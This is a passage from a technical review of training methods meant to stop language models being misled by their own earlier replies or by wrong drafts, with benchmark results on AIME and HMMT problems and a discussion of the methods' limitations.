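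Training improved Qwen3-8B by 2.5 to 4.6 points and made almost no difference to Llama. Shortening the history helped both models far more. Even after training, Qwen3-8B did worse with the whole history than the untrained version did with a shortened one. The method would also reinforce the wrong behavior in tasks where the agent needs something from early in the history, because it would reward the less informed action.

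In work on contextual drag, Cheng and colleagues tried to train a model to start again after rejecting a draft. They built 40,000 examples with wrong drafts. Each example joins GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning that the draft is incorrect to a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. Another 40,000 examples had correct drafts, which the model learned to check and reuse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four sets of competition problems.

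| Problems | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 21.2 | 27.8 |

The training recovered about two-thirds of the loss on AIME 2024 but less than a quarter on each of the other sets. On AIME 2025, the model did slightly worse than before in the runs where it had correctly rejected the draft. It also became noticeably worse at using correct drafts, even though half of the training examples taught it to reuse them.

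### Small models and cooperative users

The models in these experiments have between 3 and 20 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show how CCOPD would work on much larger or closed models. Larger models can lose more ability if the training harms their other skills, and newer models start with a smaller gap to close.

The conversations in the CCOPD training data are also artificial. The user eventually supplies every fact and never changes the question. The assistant's replies add nothing to what the user's messages state or imply, so a model could do well by learning to ignore its own earlier replies altogether.

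In Lin and colleagues' test, the trained model recalled an invented number from its own earlier reply with no loss of accuracy, which shows that it had not learned to ignore its replies altogether. But the user had told the model to remember the number and later asked for it explicitly. A model might pass this test and still overlook a useful warning or half-finished draft that nobody mentions again.

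Chen and colleagues checked whether a model trained with RLSTA uses the conversation history selectively. After training, its final answers still closely resembled its previous reply in conversations where the original model's final answer had been right, and resembled it less where that answer had been wrong. This fits selective use, but two correct solutions to the same problem often look alike even if the model ignores the first one.

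Training a model on targets taken from its own behaviour also limits what it can learn. Lin and colleagues point out that CCOPD can't correct the teacher's errors. In the bridge example, a teacher that answers correctly from the altered passage would move the student's answer from 1934 to 1931. But if the teacher answers 1937 from memory instead, the student would learn to answer 1937 too.
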